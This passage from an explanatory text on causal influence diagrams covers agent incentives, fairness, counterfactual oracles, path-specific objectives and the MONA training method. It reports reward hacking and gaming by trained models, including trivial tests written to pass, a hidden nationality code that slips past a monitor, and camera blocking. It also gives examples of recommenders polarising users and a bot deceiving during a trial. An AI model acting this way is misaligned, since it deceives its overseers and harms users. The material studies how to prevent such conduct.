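A company might try to prevent gaming by using only features that cause skill and ignoring mere signs of it. Miller and colleagues show that this can fail, because a rule's effect also depends on how difficult or expensive each feature is to change.

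Suppose study X raises skill Y, and skill raises a test score Z, with some random noise added at each step. The company rewards only the score, which has no effect on skill. An applicant can change study, the score or both, and the cost of changing them by a₁ and a₂ is

½ (C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

The applicant's best choice is a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁, so average skill changes by −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is negative, raising study and the score together takes less effort than raising each separately, and the rule improves skill.

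For example, let C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.75. The applicant raises the score by 1.25 and study by 0.75, for a total cost of 0.625. Raising the score by the same amount without studying would cost about 0.98. Skill rises by 0.75, even though the company rewards the score, which is only a sign of skill. If C₁₂ were +0.75, studying would make it more costly to raise the score, and skill would fall by 0.75.

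### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also prove that a reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement would reveal the direction of causal arrows. Suppose someone has such a method. It takes data about people's features and the costs of changing them, and it returns a rule that encourages improvement if one exists and otherwise reports failure. Suppose we also know that two variables, A and B, are directly connected, but not which way the arrow points. The argument then goes as follows:

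1. Tell the method that B is the quality to improve.
2. Set the costs so that people can change A for free, while any other change costs more than a rule could repay.
3. If the arrow runs from A to B, some change to A raises B, so the method returns a rule.
4. If it runs from B to A, no change to A can affect B, so the method reports failure.

Repeating this for each connected pair gives the direction of every arrow. Observational data alone generally can't determine these directions, so the method must rely on another source of causal knowledge, such as experiments or assumptions.

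Step 3 assumes that if A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. This assumption fails, for example, when B is A multiplied by a random number that averages zero, because A then affects how widely B varies but not its average. Miller and colleagues show that the assumption holds for a large class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

The theorem applies to methods that always give the right answer. A company that rewards open-source work on a hunch may improve its applicants' skills by luck, without knowing anything about causes. But hunches are a poor guide. Miller and colleagues cite a study of employers who rewarded punctuality, which seems likely to raise productivity but apparently did not.

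A similar result holds for the costs of changing features. Some researchers had avoided explicit causal questions by assuming that a change costs people more the more it improves them, and nothing if it doesn't improve them. Anyone who could work out such costs from data could again use them to find the direction of the causal arrows. Everitt and colleagues would like to extend the theorem to other kinds of incentive, and list as an open problem which of these can be inferred only with a causal model.

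Later research has mostly looked for ways to get the causal knowledge. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two approaches. One changes the decision rule over time and learns from people's responses. The other uses differences among rules that a decision-maker has already published, since these differences affect the outcome only through what people do. Both had been worked out only for predicting numerical scores, not for sorting people into classes. Research continues, with papers such as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026).

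*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes that a decision-maker can learn which features matter from people's attempts to game the rule. The software company could do this by announcing that it favours open-source contributors and then testing the people it hires. Before the announcement, 80% of the contributors it hired were skilled. If the figure stays at 80% once everyone contributes, contributing builds skill. If it falls to 50%, contributions were only a sign of skill, and the company has hired less skilled people in the process of learning this.

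## What the agent can actually respond to and influence

An agent can have an observation incentive for a variable it will never see, and an intervention incentive for one it can never affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) objects that the two notions therefore overstate the incentives that shape an agent's policy. A chess program always has an intervention incentive for its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. A pilot whose altimeter is beyond repair still has an observation incentive for altitude. Neither incentive helps predict the program's next move or how the pilot will fly.

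Two other notions are the *response incentive*, which is about changes in the world that affect the decision, and the *instrumental control incentive*, which is about effects of the decision that influence the utility.

### Response incentives

An agent has a response incentive for X if every optimal policy would choose differently under some change to X. More precisely, for each optimal policy there must be a value x and some background circumstances ε such that

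decision after do(X = x), given ε ≠ decision without the intervention, given ε.

Each variable in the model is a fixed function of its causes and a random background term. An analyst can therefore change X, keep the background terms the same, and compare the same case with and without the change. In the fitness tracker example, the background terms include whatever makes the tracker misread someone's activity on a particular day.

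A graph permits a response incentive for X if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision. If there is no such path, some optimal policy uses only requisite observations, none of which X can affect.

Physical activity passes this test, because a change in activity changes the step count, which changes the recommendation. The designer's skill also passes, because it affects the firmware, which affects the step count. Replacing an unskilled designer with a skilled one raises the tracker's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9, so the reading and the recommendation change in at least 20% of cases. But the system has no observation incentive for the designer's skill, because the system already observes the firmware version.

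Conversely, whether the gym clothes are dirty is worth observing, but it has no influence on the recommendation if the system can't see them. The same is true of altitude for the pilot with the broken altimeter.

A response incentive can be good or bad. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may want an AI system to have one for its shutdown button, so that the system stops when someone presses the button.

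### Instrumental control incentives

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a *nested counterfactual*, which is one hypothetical question inside another:

1. If the agent had chosen some other option d, what value would X have taken? Call this value X(d).
2. If the agent made its actual decision but X took the value X(d), what would the utility be? Call this U(X(d)).

The agent has an instrumental control incentive for X if, under every optimal policy, there is some option d for which

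E[U(X(d)) | what the agent sees] ≠ E[U | what the agent sees].

The second step isolates the part of the decision's effect that travels through X.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Suppose the user starts with moderate opinions, and that calm posts keep them moderate while provocative posts polarise them. The expected number of clicks is as follows.

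| User's opinions | Calm posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 4 |
| Polarised | 3 | 8 |

The system shows provocative posts because they polarise the user and earn 8 clicks, while calm posts earn 5. If it showed provocative posts but the user's opinions stayed as calm posts would have left them, it would earn only 4 clicks. Since 4 differs from 8, the system has an instrumental control incentive for the user's opinions.

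A graph allows the incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision can't affect X, then X(d) always equals X, and if X can't affect the utility, the agent gains nothing by changing it. When there is such a path, the incentive exists in a model where each variable after the decision on that path copies the one before it.

The user's original opinions fail the test because the recommender can't change the past, although the graph does permit an intervention incentive for them.

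### The four incentives compared

The questions in this table follow *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, an overview of this research.

| Incentive | Question | What must hold in the model | When the graph permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What would the agent like to know before deciding? | Seeing X first raises V\* | X is d-connected to a utility node the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations |
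| Response | Which changes does its decision follow? | Every optimal policy chooses differently under some change to X | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Intervention | What would it like to control? | A new rule for X raises V\* | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control | What is it both able and motivated to control? | Utility would differ if X alone took the value it would have had under another decision | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node |

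In the fitness tracker diagram, the tests give these results:

| Variable | Observation | Response | Intervention | Instrumental control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Designer's skill | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gym clothes, unseen | yes | no | no | no |
| Distance estimate | no | no | no | no |
| Fitness | not defined | no | yes | yes |

Response incentives depend on whether X influences what the agent sees, so X can have one even if learning X separately would add nothing. The designer's skill is an example, and it shows that response incentives are not just the old incentives with the unreachable variables removed.

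If a graph permits an instrumental control incentive for X, it also permits an intervention incentive for X, because X has a directed path to a utility node. But a particular model can have an instrumental control incentive without an intervention incentive. For example, the recommender influences the user's opinions in order to get clicks. Its posts already produce the opinions that earn the most clicks, so it would gain nothing from controlling those opinions directly, and the value of control is 0. The value of control measures only what the agent would gain from more control, so it can miss influence the agent already uses.

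### Predicting grades fairly

Everitt and colleagues apply response incentives to a hypothetical university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. In their example, race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education, which influences grades. Gender influences none of these. The program receives each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

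Suppose two racial groups are the same size. A strong school takes 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and everyone else goes to a weak school. Later, 90% of students from the strong school and 10% of students from the weak one get high grades. The program predicts whether a student's grades will be high or low and receives a reward of 1 when it is right.

The program is right 90% of the time when it can see a student's school, and seeing race as well would not improve its accuracy, so there is no observation incentive on race. There is still a response incentive on race, because in at least 60% of cases the school, and therefore the prediction, would have been different if the student's race had been different.

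If the university removes the school from the program's inputs, race can no longer influence the prediction. The program then guesses and is right half the time. If race were an input, the program would predict high grades for group A and low grades for group B, and be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time.

| What the program sees | Accuracy | Gain from also seeing race | Response incentive for race |
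|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and school | 0.90 | 0 | yes |
| Gender only | 0.50 | 0.24 | no |

The response incentive matters because of its link to *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if a person would have had the same chance of each outcome had their race, gender or other sensitive attribute been different. To check this, an analyst uses the facts of the case to infer what they can about the person's background circumstances, then changes the attribute and works out the new decision.

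Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues' graphical test only shows whether unfairness is possible. Both tests flag race here. Kusner and colleagues' test also flags gender, because a badly trained program could use it, but the response incentive test does not, because an accurate program can ignore it.

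Removing the school makes the program fair by this standard, but lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50% and gives it an observation incentive for race. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system in this position may get access to a sensitive attribute through an unexpected correlation with one of its inputs. For example, a postcode added later could give the program information about race.

Some researchers consider counterfactual fairness too strict, because an attribute may influence a decision only through something that is a reasonable basis for the decision. Carey and colleagues suggest requiring both an observation incentive and a response incentive before concluding that a system has an incentive to be unfair. In their example, a program predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race has only a response incentive, because it influences address but adds no useful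 information beyond it. Age has only an observation incentive, because it affects accidents but doesn't influence the program's inputs.

The combined rule separates the two universities in the Berkeley example, since gender has a response incentive at both but an observation incentive only at the one that wants to admit men. The rule is more questionable for grade prediction, where both versions of the program pass even though the one given the school widens a racial gap without any incentive to observe race. That version predicts high grades for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points, while the gap in actual high grades is 48 points (74% and 26%). Ashurst and colleagues, cited in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), call this kind of disparity introduced unfairness.

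### A forecaster that influences what it forecasts

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that if people read its answers and it earns reward for accuracy, a directed path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. For example, a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy could cause the bankruptcy by frightening investors.

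Suppose a company has a 30% chance of going bankrupt if nobody reads a forecast. The chance rises to 90% if people read a forecast of bankruptcy and falls to 20% if they read a forecast of survival. A forecasting system earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Forecasting bankruptcy earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and forecasting survival earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the system forecasts bankruptcy. If it forecast bankruptcy but the chance of bankruptcy were 20%, as it is after a forecast of survival, it would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Its expected score depends on how the forecast affects the company, so it has an instrumental control incentive for the company's fate.

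Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, proposed in 2017, is meant to remove this incentive. After someone submits a question, a biased coin determines what happens to the answer:

- In *read mode*, people read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not it is correct.
- In *reward mode*, nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine compares it with the answer and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

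The system can influence the world only in read mode, but it would gain from doing so only in reward mode. Forecasting survival now earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in reward mode and forecasting bankruptcy earns −0.4, so the system forecasts survival, however rarely the coin selects reward mode.

To see this on a graph, the analyst has to draw a separate diagram for each mode. A combined diagram would contain both the arrow from the answer to the world and the arrow from the world to the reward, so the test would still permit the incentive.

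The system must also have no information about the mode when it answers. Every answer earns 0 in read mode, so a system that could detect that mode would have no incentive to answer accurately. Even a perfect counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. This is a drawback for questions such as next week's share price, because traders who read the forecast may make it wrong.

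### Rewarding predicted clicks

The recommender's designers can't stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from posts through influenced opinions to the reward. In the example above, the model predicts 5 clicks for calm posts and 4 for provocative ones, so the system shows calm posts and the company gets 5 clicks instead of 8.

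This works only if the predictions describe the original user. If the model learned from people who had already spent weeks looking at provocative posts, it might predict 8 clicks for those posts, and the system would show them again. To avoid this, the designers could train the model on clicks from people who each saw only one post.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Political opinions are an example, because designers may have no acceptable way to rank them in a reward. Market prices are another, because deliberately influencing them may be illegal.

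A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate variables had the values they would take under some default action. Let Z be the delicate variables and ā the default. The agent then maximizes

E[U if the agent takes action a, but Z takes the value Z(ā)].

If the default is to show calm posts, this gives the same scores as predicting clicks from moderate opinions.

Nobody can observe these scores directly, because real users' clicks reflect the opinions they actually have. Experiments alone can't determine the scores either, except for effects within a single time step. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues that gets around this by making further assumptions and inferring users' opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour.

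### Side effects and intent

A path-specific objective doesn't stop the agent from changing delicate variables by accident. Suppose moderate users would click on provocative posts 6 times instead of 4. The system that earns reward for predicted clicks then shows provocative posts, because 6 is more than 5, and the user becomes polarised anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variables to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They say proving such stability is an open problem.

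An agent may also systematically influence a variable without having an incentive to do so. Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that removing a control incentive for one variable may achieve little if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because pursuing the proxy can lead to the same decisions. Farquhar and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* with the related point that an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable that carries information about its utility.

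A chapter of Carey's thesis, which has the same title as the 2025 revision of *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, defines a separate notion for such effects. An agent has an *impact incentive* for a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a certain distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The graph permits an impact incentive whenever both the variable and some utility node are downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from one to the other. If the baseline is to show calm posts, the system that polarises users by accident has an impact incentive for their opinions but no instrumental control incentive.

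Designers can reduce such effects with an *impact measure*, which penalises distance from the baseline. If the penalty for polarising the user is 2 points, provocative posts score 6 − 2 = 4 and the system returns to calm posts. But the user's opinions now affect the system's score, so it again has an instrumental control incentive for them, this time to keep them as they were. Carey thinks an impact measure is suitable if designers want the system to defend users against extremist content creators, for example. If users should be free to develop new interests, a path-specific objective is more suitable, because it gives the system no incentive to prevent their opinions from changing.

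Whether an agent *intends* to influence a variable is a separate question. Under earlier definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ward and colleagues (2024), it does if some worse policy would do at least as well as the agent's own were the effect on the variable guaranteed. Carey calls this *additive* intent and adds a *subtractive* version, in which the agent's policy would do no better than the alternative policy if it lost its effect on the variable. In both versions, the analyst looks for the smallest set of variables that meets the condition, and uses a model of what the agent believes, which may differ from reality.

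The two versions disagree about the original recommender, which earns reward for real clicks. Provocative posts earn 8 and calm posts earn 5.

- Additive: if the user became polarised anyway, calm posts would earn only 3. They would not catch up with 8, so the system doesn't intend to change opinions.
- Subtractive: if the user stayed moderate, provocative posts would earn 4. They would lose their advantage over calm posts, so the system does intend to change opinions.

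The subtractive answer seems better here, because the system would not choose provocative posts if they didn't polarise people. If moderate users clicked on provocative posts 6 times instead of 4, the system would show those posts even if they didn't polarise anyone, so it would have neither kind of intent. It would still have an instrumental control incentive, because polarising the user raises its clicks from 6 to 8. All three notions have the same graphical test, so we need the numbers to tell them apart.

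The result can also depend on what the analyst treats as the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a program trained by Q-learning to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. If the whole program is an agent that maximizes reward, it has an instrumental control incentive for the next state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, its utility depends on the current state and the action, and the next state is a side effect. The program behaves identically under both descriptions. Its estimates already include the value of the next state, just as a badly trained click model's predictions include the effect of polarising people.

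### Training without the incentive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested whether removing control incentives changes what trained systems do. Their concern is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In particular, a system trained by reinforcement learning may use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. The method's full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training adjusts the system to maximize the current reward plus all later rewards. MONA adjusts it to maximize

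reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step.

The approval score reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on. It must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for tests that are valid and correct, but no extra reward for tests that cover the problem well. Suppose any correct tests earn 1, and the code earns another 1 if the tests are trivial but only 0.6 on average if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours trivial tests, because they earn 2 in total and thorough tests earn 1.6. A system trained on the first step's reward alone has no incentive to prefer either kind, because both earn 1. If the overseer adds 0.5 for thorough tests, the system writes thorough tests.

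Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that, at each step, a system under ordinary training has instrumental control incentives for all later states and rewards, while a system under MONA has them only for the current step's state, reward and approval.

They tried the method in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary training can produce | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
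| Write tests, then code | tests that are correct but trivial to pass | varied tests that represent the problem well |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | a hidden code for the applicant's nationality that a monitor misses | a summary and decision that don't use nationality |
| Push blocks past a camera in a grid world | blocking the camera in order to score twice | scoring with one block |

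The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and had two steps each. The third had longer sequences and much simpler agents. In all three, ordinary training led to multi-step reward hacking and MONA did not. In the programming task, ten systems were trained with each method. The ordinary systems earned higher rewards in training but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests, where the MONA systems did much better.

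This is good evidence that removing the incentive can change behaviour, but all three settings were built to make the hack available. MONA also leaves other incentives in place. A system can still gain from a single misleading action, such as telling users what they want to hear, or from persuading the overseer that a bad action is a good one. A system that has acquired goals in some other way may pursue a multi-step hack that its training doesn't reward. If approval depends on observed outcomes, multi-step hacking can return, because the approval then works like the Q-learner's estimates.

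The method may also reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

Other experiments keep the training fixed and vary the incentive in the task. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places language-model agents in simulated workplaces where documents describe the official procedure and logs or notes reveal a shortcut. Two versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it helps the agent in only one of them. Comparing these versions shows whether the shortcut's usefulness affects the agent's behaviour.

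*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models changed their behaviour when the structure of a bargaining or committee task rewarded manipulation. In one task, the effect on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than twice that on Claude Opus 4.7. But in an email-sorting experiment, an incentive that was only stated in the prompt made no difference, as predicted beforehand. An analyst who draws a utility node for a goal that appears only in a prompt may therefore predict incentives that the model doesn't act on.

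## Problems with several decisions or several agents

When an agent makes a series of decisions, observing a variable can help with one decision but not the next. Suppose the agent in the printer example can wait or repair on Monday as well as on Tuesday, and a repair on Monday leaves the printer working on Tuesday with probability 0.6. An agent that sees Monday's state waits if the printer works, repairs it if it doesn't, and earns 0.88 on average. An agent that can't see Monday's state does best to repair every Monday, which earns 0.84 on average. Seeing Monday's state is therefore worth 0.04 for Monday's decision, but nothing for Tuesday's, because by then the agent sees Tuesday's state.

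Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define a variable's value of information for a particular decision, and let the agent revise its policy at its other decisions when it gains or loses the observation. Instrumental control incentives also belong to particular decisions, because an agent can influence Tuesday's state through its action on Monday but not through its action on Tuesday, which comes after the state is set.

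### Paying to repair a sensor

An early action can also determine what the agent will see later. Suppose the calorie recommender's tracker is faulty, and before it makes a recommendation the system can pay a price c for a repair that makes the readings 90% accurate. If a tracker is right with probability a, the system can follow its readings or do the opposite, so it earns

max(a, 1 − a) + 0.5.

The system should pay for the repair only if c is less than 0.9 − max(a, 1 − a).

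| Fault | Accuracy before repair | Earnings without repair | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings are random | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Bad firmware | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Readings are mostly reversed | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The repair improves fitness only through a later decision, along the path repair → tracker → step count → calories → fitness. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive for the step count at the repair decision, where it influences the sensor to learn from it. It has no such incentive at the calorie decision, because the tracker has already taken the reading.

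The firmware version now becomes worth observing too. Observing it was worth nothing for the calorie decision, because the system follows the readings under either version. But suppose half of all trackers have the bad version and replacing it carries a penalty of 0.1. A system that can't see the version gains nothing on average by replacing it, because the average rise in accuracy is also 0.1. A system that can see it replaces only the bad version, which gains 0.1 after the penalty, half the time. Seeing the version is therefore worth 0.05 for the replacement decision.

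### Reducing several decisions to one

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision tests to problems with several decisions. An analyst can fix the policies at all decisions but one, or treat the agent's complete plan as a single choice.

Fixing the other policies can give badly wrong values, because a change at one decision may alter what is best at another. These are the system's earnings when the tracker's readings are mostly reversed:

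| | Follow the reading | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Repair | 1.4 − c | 0.6 − c |

If the analyst fixes the calorie policy at "do the opposite", which is best without a repair, even a free repair appears to lose 0.7. If the analyst fixes it at "follow the reading", the repair appears to gain 0.7. The repair's real value is 0.1, the difference between the best plan with a free repair and the best plan without one.

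Because an incentive can depend on other policies, Carey asks whether it exists under all optimal policies, some optimal policy, all policies or some policy. In his example, an agent opens a combination lock by choosing two digits, and the right code is 9, 9. If it chooses 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive for the second digit. If it chooses 8 first, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is. The incentive therefore exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy. An analyst can still use the single-decision graphical tests by redrawing the other decisions as chance nodes. If the test then rules out a response, instrumental control or impact incentive, that incentive is absent in all four senses.

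Treating the complete plan as one choice gives the right V\*, since the agent compares all four entries in the table. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* uses a policy node like this to study agents whose actions a user can override. But with a single choice, the analyst cannot tell which decision an incentive belongs to. The printer's state on Monday might be worth knowing for the plan as a whole, but the diagram would not show that it matters only on Monday. The method also fails with several agents, because no single agent chooses everyone's plan.

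### Sufficient recall

A better approach keeps the decisions separate and solves them in reverse order. Nilsson and Lauritzen, in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2000), start with the last decision and look for a rule that is best whatever policies the agent followed earlier. They then treat that decision as a chance node that follows this rule and move to the previous decision.

This works if the agent has *sufficient recall*, which means that at each decision it would gain nothing from knowing which policies it followed earlier. To check this on a graph, the modeller gives each decision an extra parent that represents its policy. There must be an order of the decisions in which, for each decision D,

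the policies at earlier decisions are d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of D, given D and its observations.

An agent that remembers all its past observations and choices always has sufficient recall. An agent that sees only the current state of a Markov decision process also has it, because nothing it has forgotten would help it choose. The pig breeder who knows only the current month's test result lacks sufficient recall, because how likely a pig is to be ill depends partly on the rule the breeder used for earlier injections.

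The reversed tracker shows what fails without sufficient recall. Suppose that when the system recommends calories, it can't tell whether it has repaired the tracker. No calorie rule is best in both cases, so the system can't solve the last decision first. It could try to improve one policy at a time, but this can leave it stuck with a worse plan. If the repair carries a penalty of 0.05, the best plan is to repair the tracker and follow it, which earns 1.35. A system that starts with no repair and does the opposite of each reading earns 1.3, and it does worse if it changes either policy alone. If it could see whether it had made the repair, it could find the best calorie rule for each case and then decide whether to repair.

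This is a practical problem for software. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) notes that one existing solver assumes perfect recall and another may miss the best strategy in some diagrams with limited memory.

### Which observations can matter

With several decisions, deleting one link can make another deletable. Suppose the calorie system chooses a background colour for its app in the morning, when it can see the gym clothes. Later it recommends calories, when it can see the colour and the person's actual activity. The d-connection test removes the link from colour to calories because the colour adds nothing to what activity already shows. The colour then can't affect fitness, so the test also removes the link from clothes to colour. Before the first deletion, the test would have kept this link, because the clothes carry information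 about fitness and the colour had a path to fitness through the calorie recommendation.

Nilsson and Lauritzen remove such links by working backward from the last decision. One pass in this order is enough if the agent has sufficient recall. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that the resulting test is complete. With sufficient recall, a chance variable has positive value for a decision in at least one model if and only if its link to that decision survives the deletions. To test a variable that the agent can't yet see, the analyst first adds the link and checks that the agent still has sufficient recall.

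The difficulty in the proof is that a later decision may do an earlier one's work. Suppose both decisions can see a coin, and the agent earns 1 if its final choice matches the coin. The second decision can manage this alone, so seeing the coin is worth nothing for the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore build a model in which the first decision controls what the second one sees. It is equivalent to the following game:

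1. Two boxes each contain a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and a coin flip selects one of the boxes.
2. The first decision opens a box, and the agent sees the card inside.
3. The second decision names a box and a colour. The agent earns 1 if that box contains that colour, and another 1 if the coin selected that box.

If the agent sees the coin before both decisions, it opens the selected box and always earns 2. If it sees the coin only before the second, it opens the wrong box half the time. When it does, its best option is to name the selected box and guess the colour, which earns 1.5 on average. Its overall average is therefore 1.75, so seeing the coin before the first decision is worth 0.25.

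The test applies, for example, to an AI system that receives suggestions from a person who knows more about the goal. It shows that the suggestions can be worth observing, which supports an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from the person's orders.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past choices. Suppose an agent earns 1 if two of its choices match. The link from the first choice to the second remains after the deletions. But the agent can plan to choose the same option both times, so remembering the first choice doesn't increase its payoff.

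### Remembering a past choice

A past choice can be worth remembering if it records something the agent has since forgotten. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent sees how a coin landed before its first decision and has to name that side in its second. If the agent can see its first choice when making the second, it can use that choice as a note to itself and always earn 1. Otherwise it earns 0.5 on average. The app's background colour could serve the same purpose if the agent saw nothing else when making the calorie decision. Green could mean dirty clothes, and remembering the colour would then be worth 0.4.

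These agents lack sufficient recall, so the complete test doesn't apply. A criterion that Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020 can rule out some observations and remembered choices in such problems, but it was still unknown in 2024 whether it finds all those that the graph can rule out. Carey, Lee and Evans proved part of the answer. Every observation in a graph has positive value in some model if the graph meets these conditions:

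- Every decision can affect the utility.
- Every observation is informative about the utility, given the decision and what else the agent sees at that point.
- Every observation is still informative to someone who knows all the other decisions and everything else the agent sees when making them.

They prove that one of the conditions in Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is necessary, and leave open whether the rest are. Their proof has to stop other decisions from passing on the information in question. In one graph, an intermediate decision can work out a hidden bit from what it observes and pass it to the final decision, which then doesn't need its own observation. To prevent this, they replace the hidden bit with two bits and give the intermediate decision only two options, which are too few to convey both.

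Van Merwijk and colleagues left the extension of intervention incentives to several decisions for future work. The single-decision proof that variables failing the test aren't worth changing carries over directly, but completeness would need a new proof.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information could be worth before the payoffs are fixed. It divides the best expected payoff with extra information by the best without it, and finds the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs allow. For example, a buyer is offered a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. If buying a good car and declining a lemon are each worth 1 and mistakes are worth 0, the buyer expects 0.5 without an inspection and 1 with one, a ratio of 2. No other non-negative payoffs give a higher ratio.

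For an agent that forgets nothing, the largest ratio from seeing everything is provably always a whole number, while the largest ratio from perfect memory can be a fraction. Both ratios are hard to compute in large problems, and the ratio for memory is harder under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

### Information that hurts in a game

In a game, an observation can have negative value because other agents may react to what the observer knows. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) describes a game between Alice and an investment bot called Bobble. Alice can walk out or begin a free trial. If Bobble behaves well in the trial, it receives her money to invest, and can then either share the proceeds or steal from her. The following payoffs are illustrative.

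| Outcome | Alice | Bobble |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out | 1 | 0 |
| Bobble misbehaves in the trial | 1 | 0 |
| Bobble behaves well throughout | 4 | 4 |
| Bobble behaves well in the trial, then steals | 0 | 6 |

Suppose Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over. It then has to misbehave with the same probability p at both stages, so if Alice begins the trial, it expects

(1 − p) × [4(1 − p) + 6p] = 4 − 2p − 2p².

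This is highest at p = 0, so Bobble always behaves well. Alice can work this out, so she begins the trial and both get 4.

Now suppose Bobble can see which stage it is in, and Alice knows this. Bobble would behave well in the trial and then steal, so Alice walks out. She gets 1 and Bobble gets 0. The observation has a value of −4 for Bobble, and Alice loses 3. Bobble would like to promise to ignore what it sees, but once it has the money, it gains 2 by breaking the promise.

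The loss occurs because Alice knows that Bobble can see the stage. If Bobble could see it secretly, Alice would still begin the trial and Bobble would get 6. An analyst who fixed Alice's policy would therefore value the observation at +2.

### The actor and the critic

Fixing another policy can also hide an incentive. In *actor-critic* learning, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses the action with the highest estimate. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) models them as two agents. If the critic's estimate for the chosen action is Y and the actual reward is R, the actor's utility is Y and the critic's is −(R − Y)².

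Suppose the recommender that polarises its users works this way. A well-trained critic estimates 8 clicks for provocative posts and 5 for calm ones, so the actor shows provocative posts. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate of 8, whatever then happens to users' opinions. No directed path runs from the actor's choice through those opinions to its utility, so under the single-decision test the actor has no instrumental control incentive for users' opinions.

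Yet the actor behaves as if it wanted to polarise people. If provocative posts stopped polarising people and earned only 4 clicks, the critic would learn the new figure and the actor would switch to calm posts. The test does not detect this because it keeps the critic's estimates fixed.

Modelling only the critic as an agent doesn't help. The state and the reward don't lie on the path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so the test shows no incentive to control them. Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams. Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong because it leaves out the actor's decision. They say a test for several agents should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, but they don't provide one.

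As with the Q-learning program, the test gives the expected answer if the analyst leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent.

Kenton and colleagues suggest a condition for trusting the single-decision test. Apart from the decision under study, no rule in the diagram should adapt when another rule changes. The critic fails this condition, and so does a click model that engineers retrain on data from users the recommender has already influenced.

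To apply the condition, someone must separate the rules that govern a system from its ordinary variables. In a comment on Kenton's online summary of the paper, Carey doubted that there is always a correct way to do this, and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Kenton expected that a less detailed diagram would usually still show whether a system contains an agent, but not necessarily how many.

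## Agents that do not reason causally, and diagrams that are wrong

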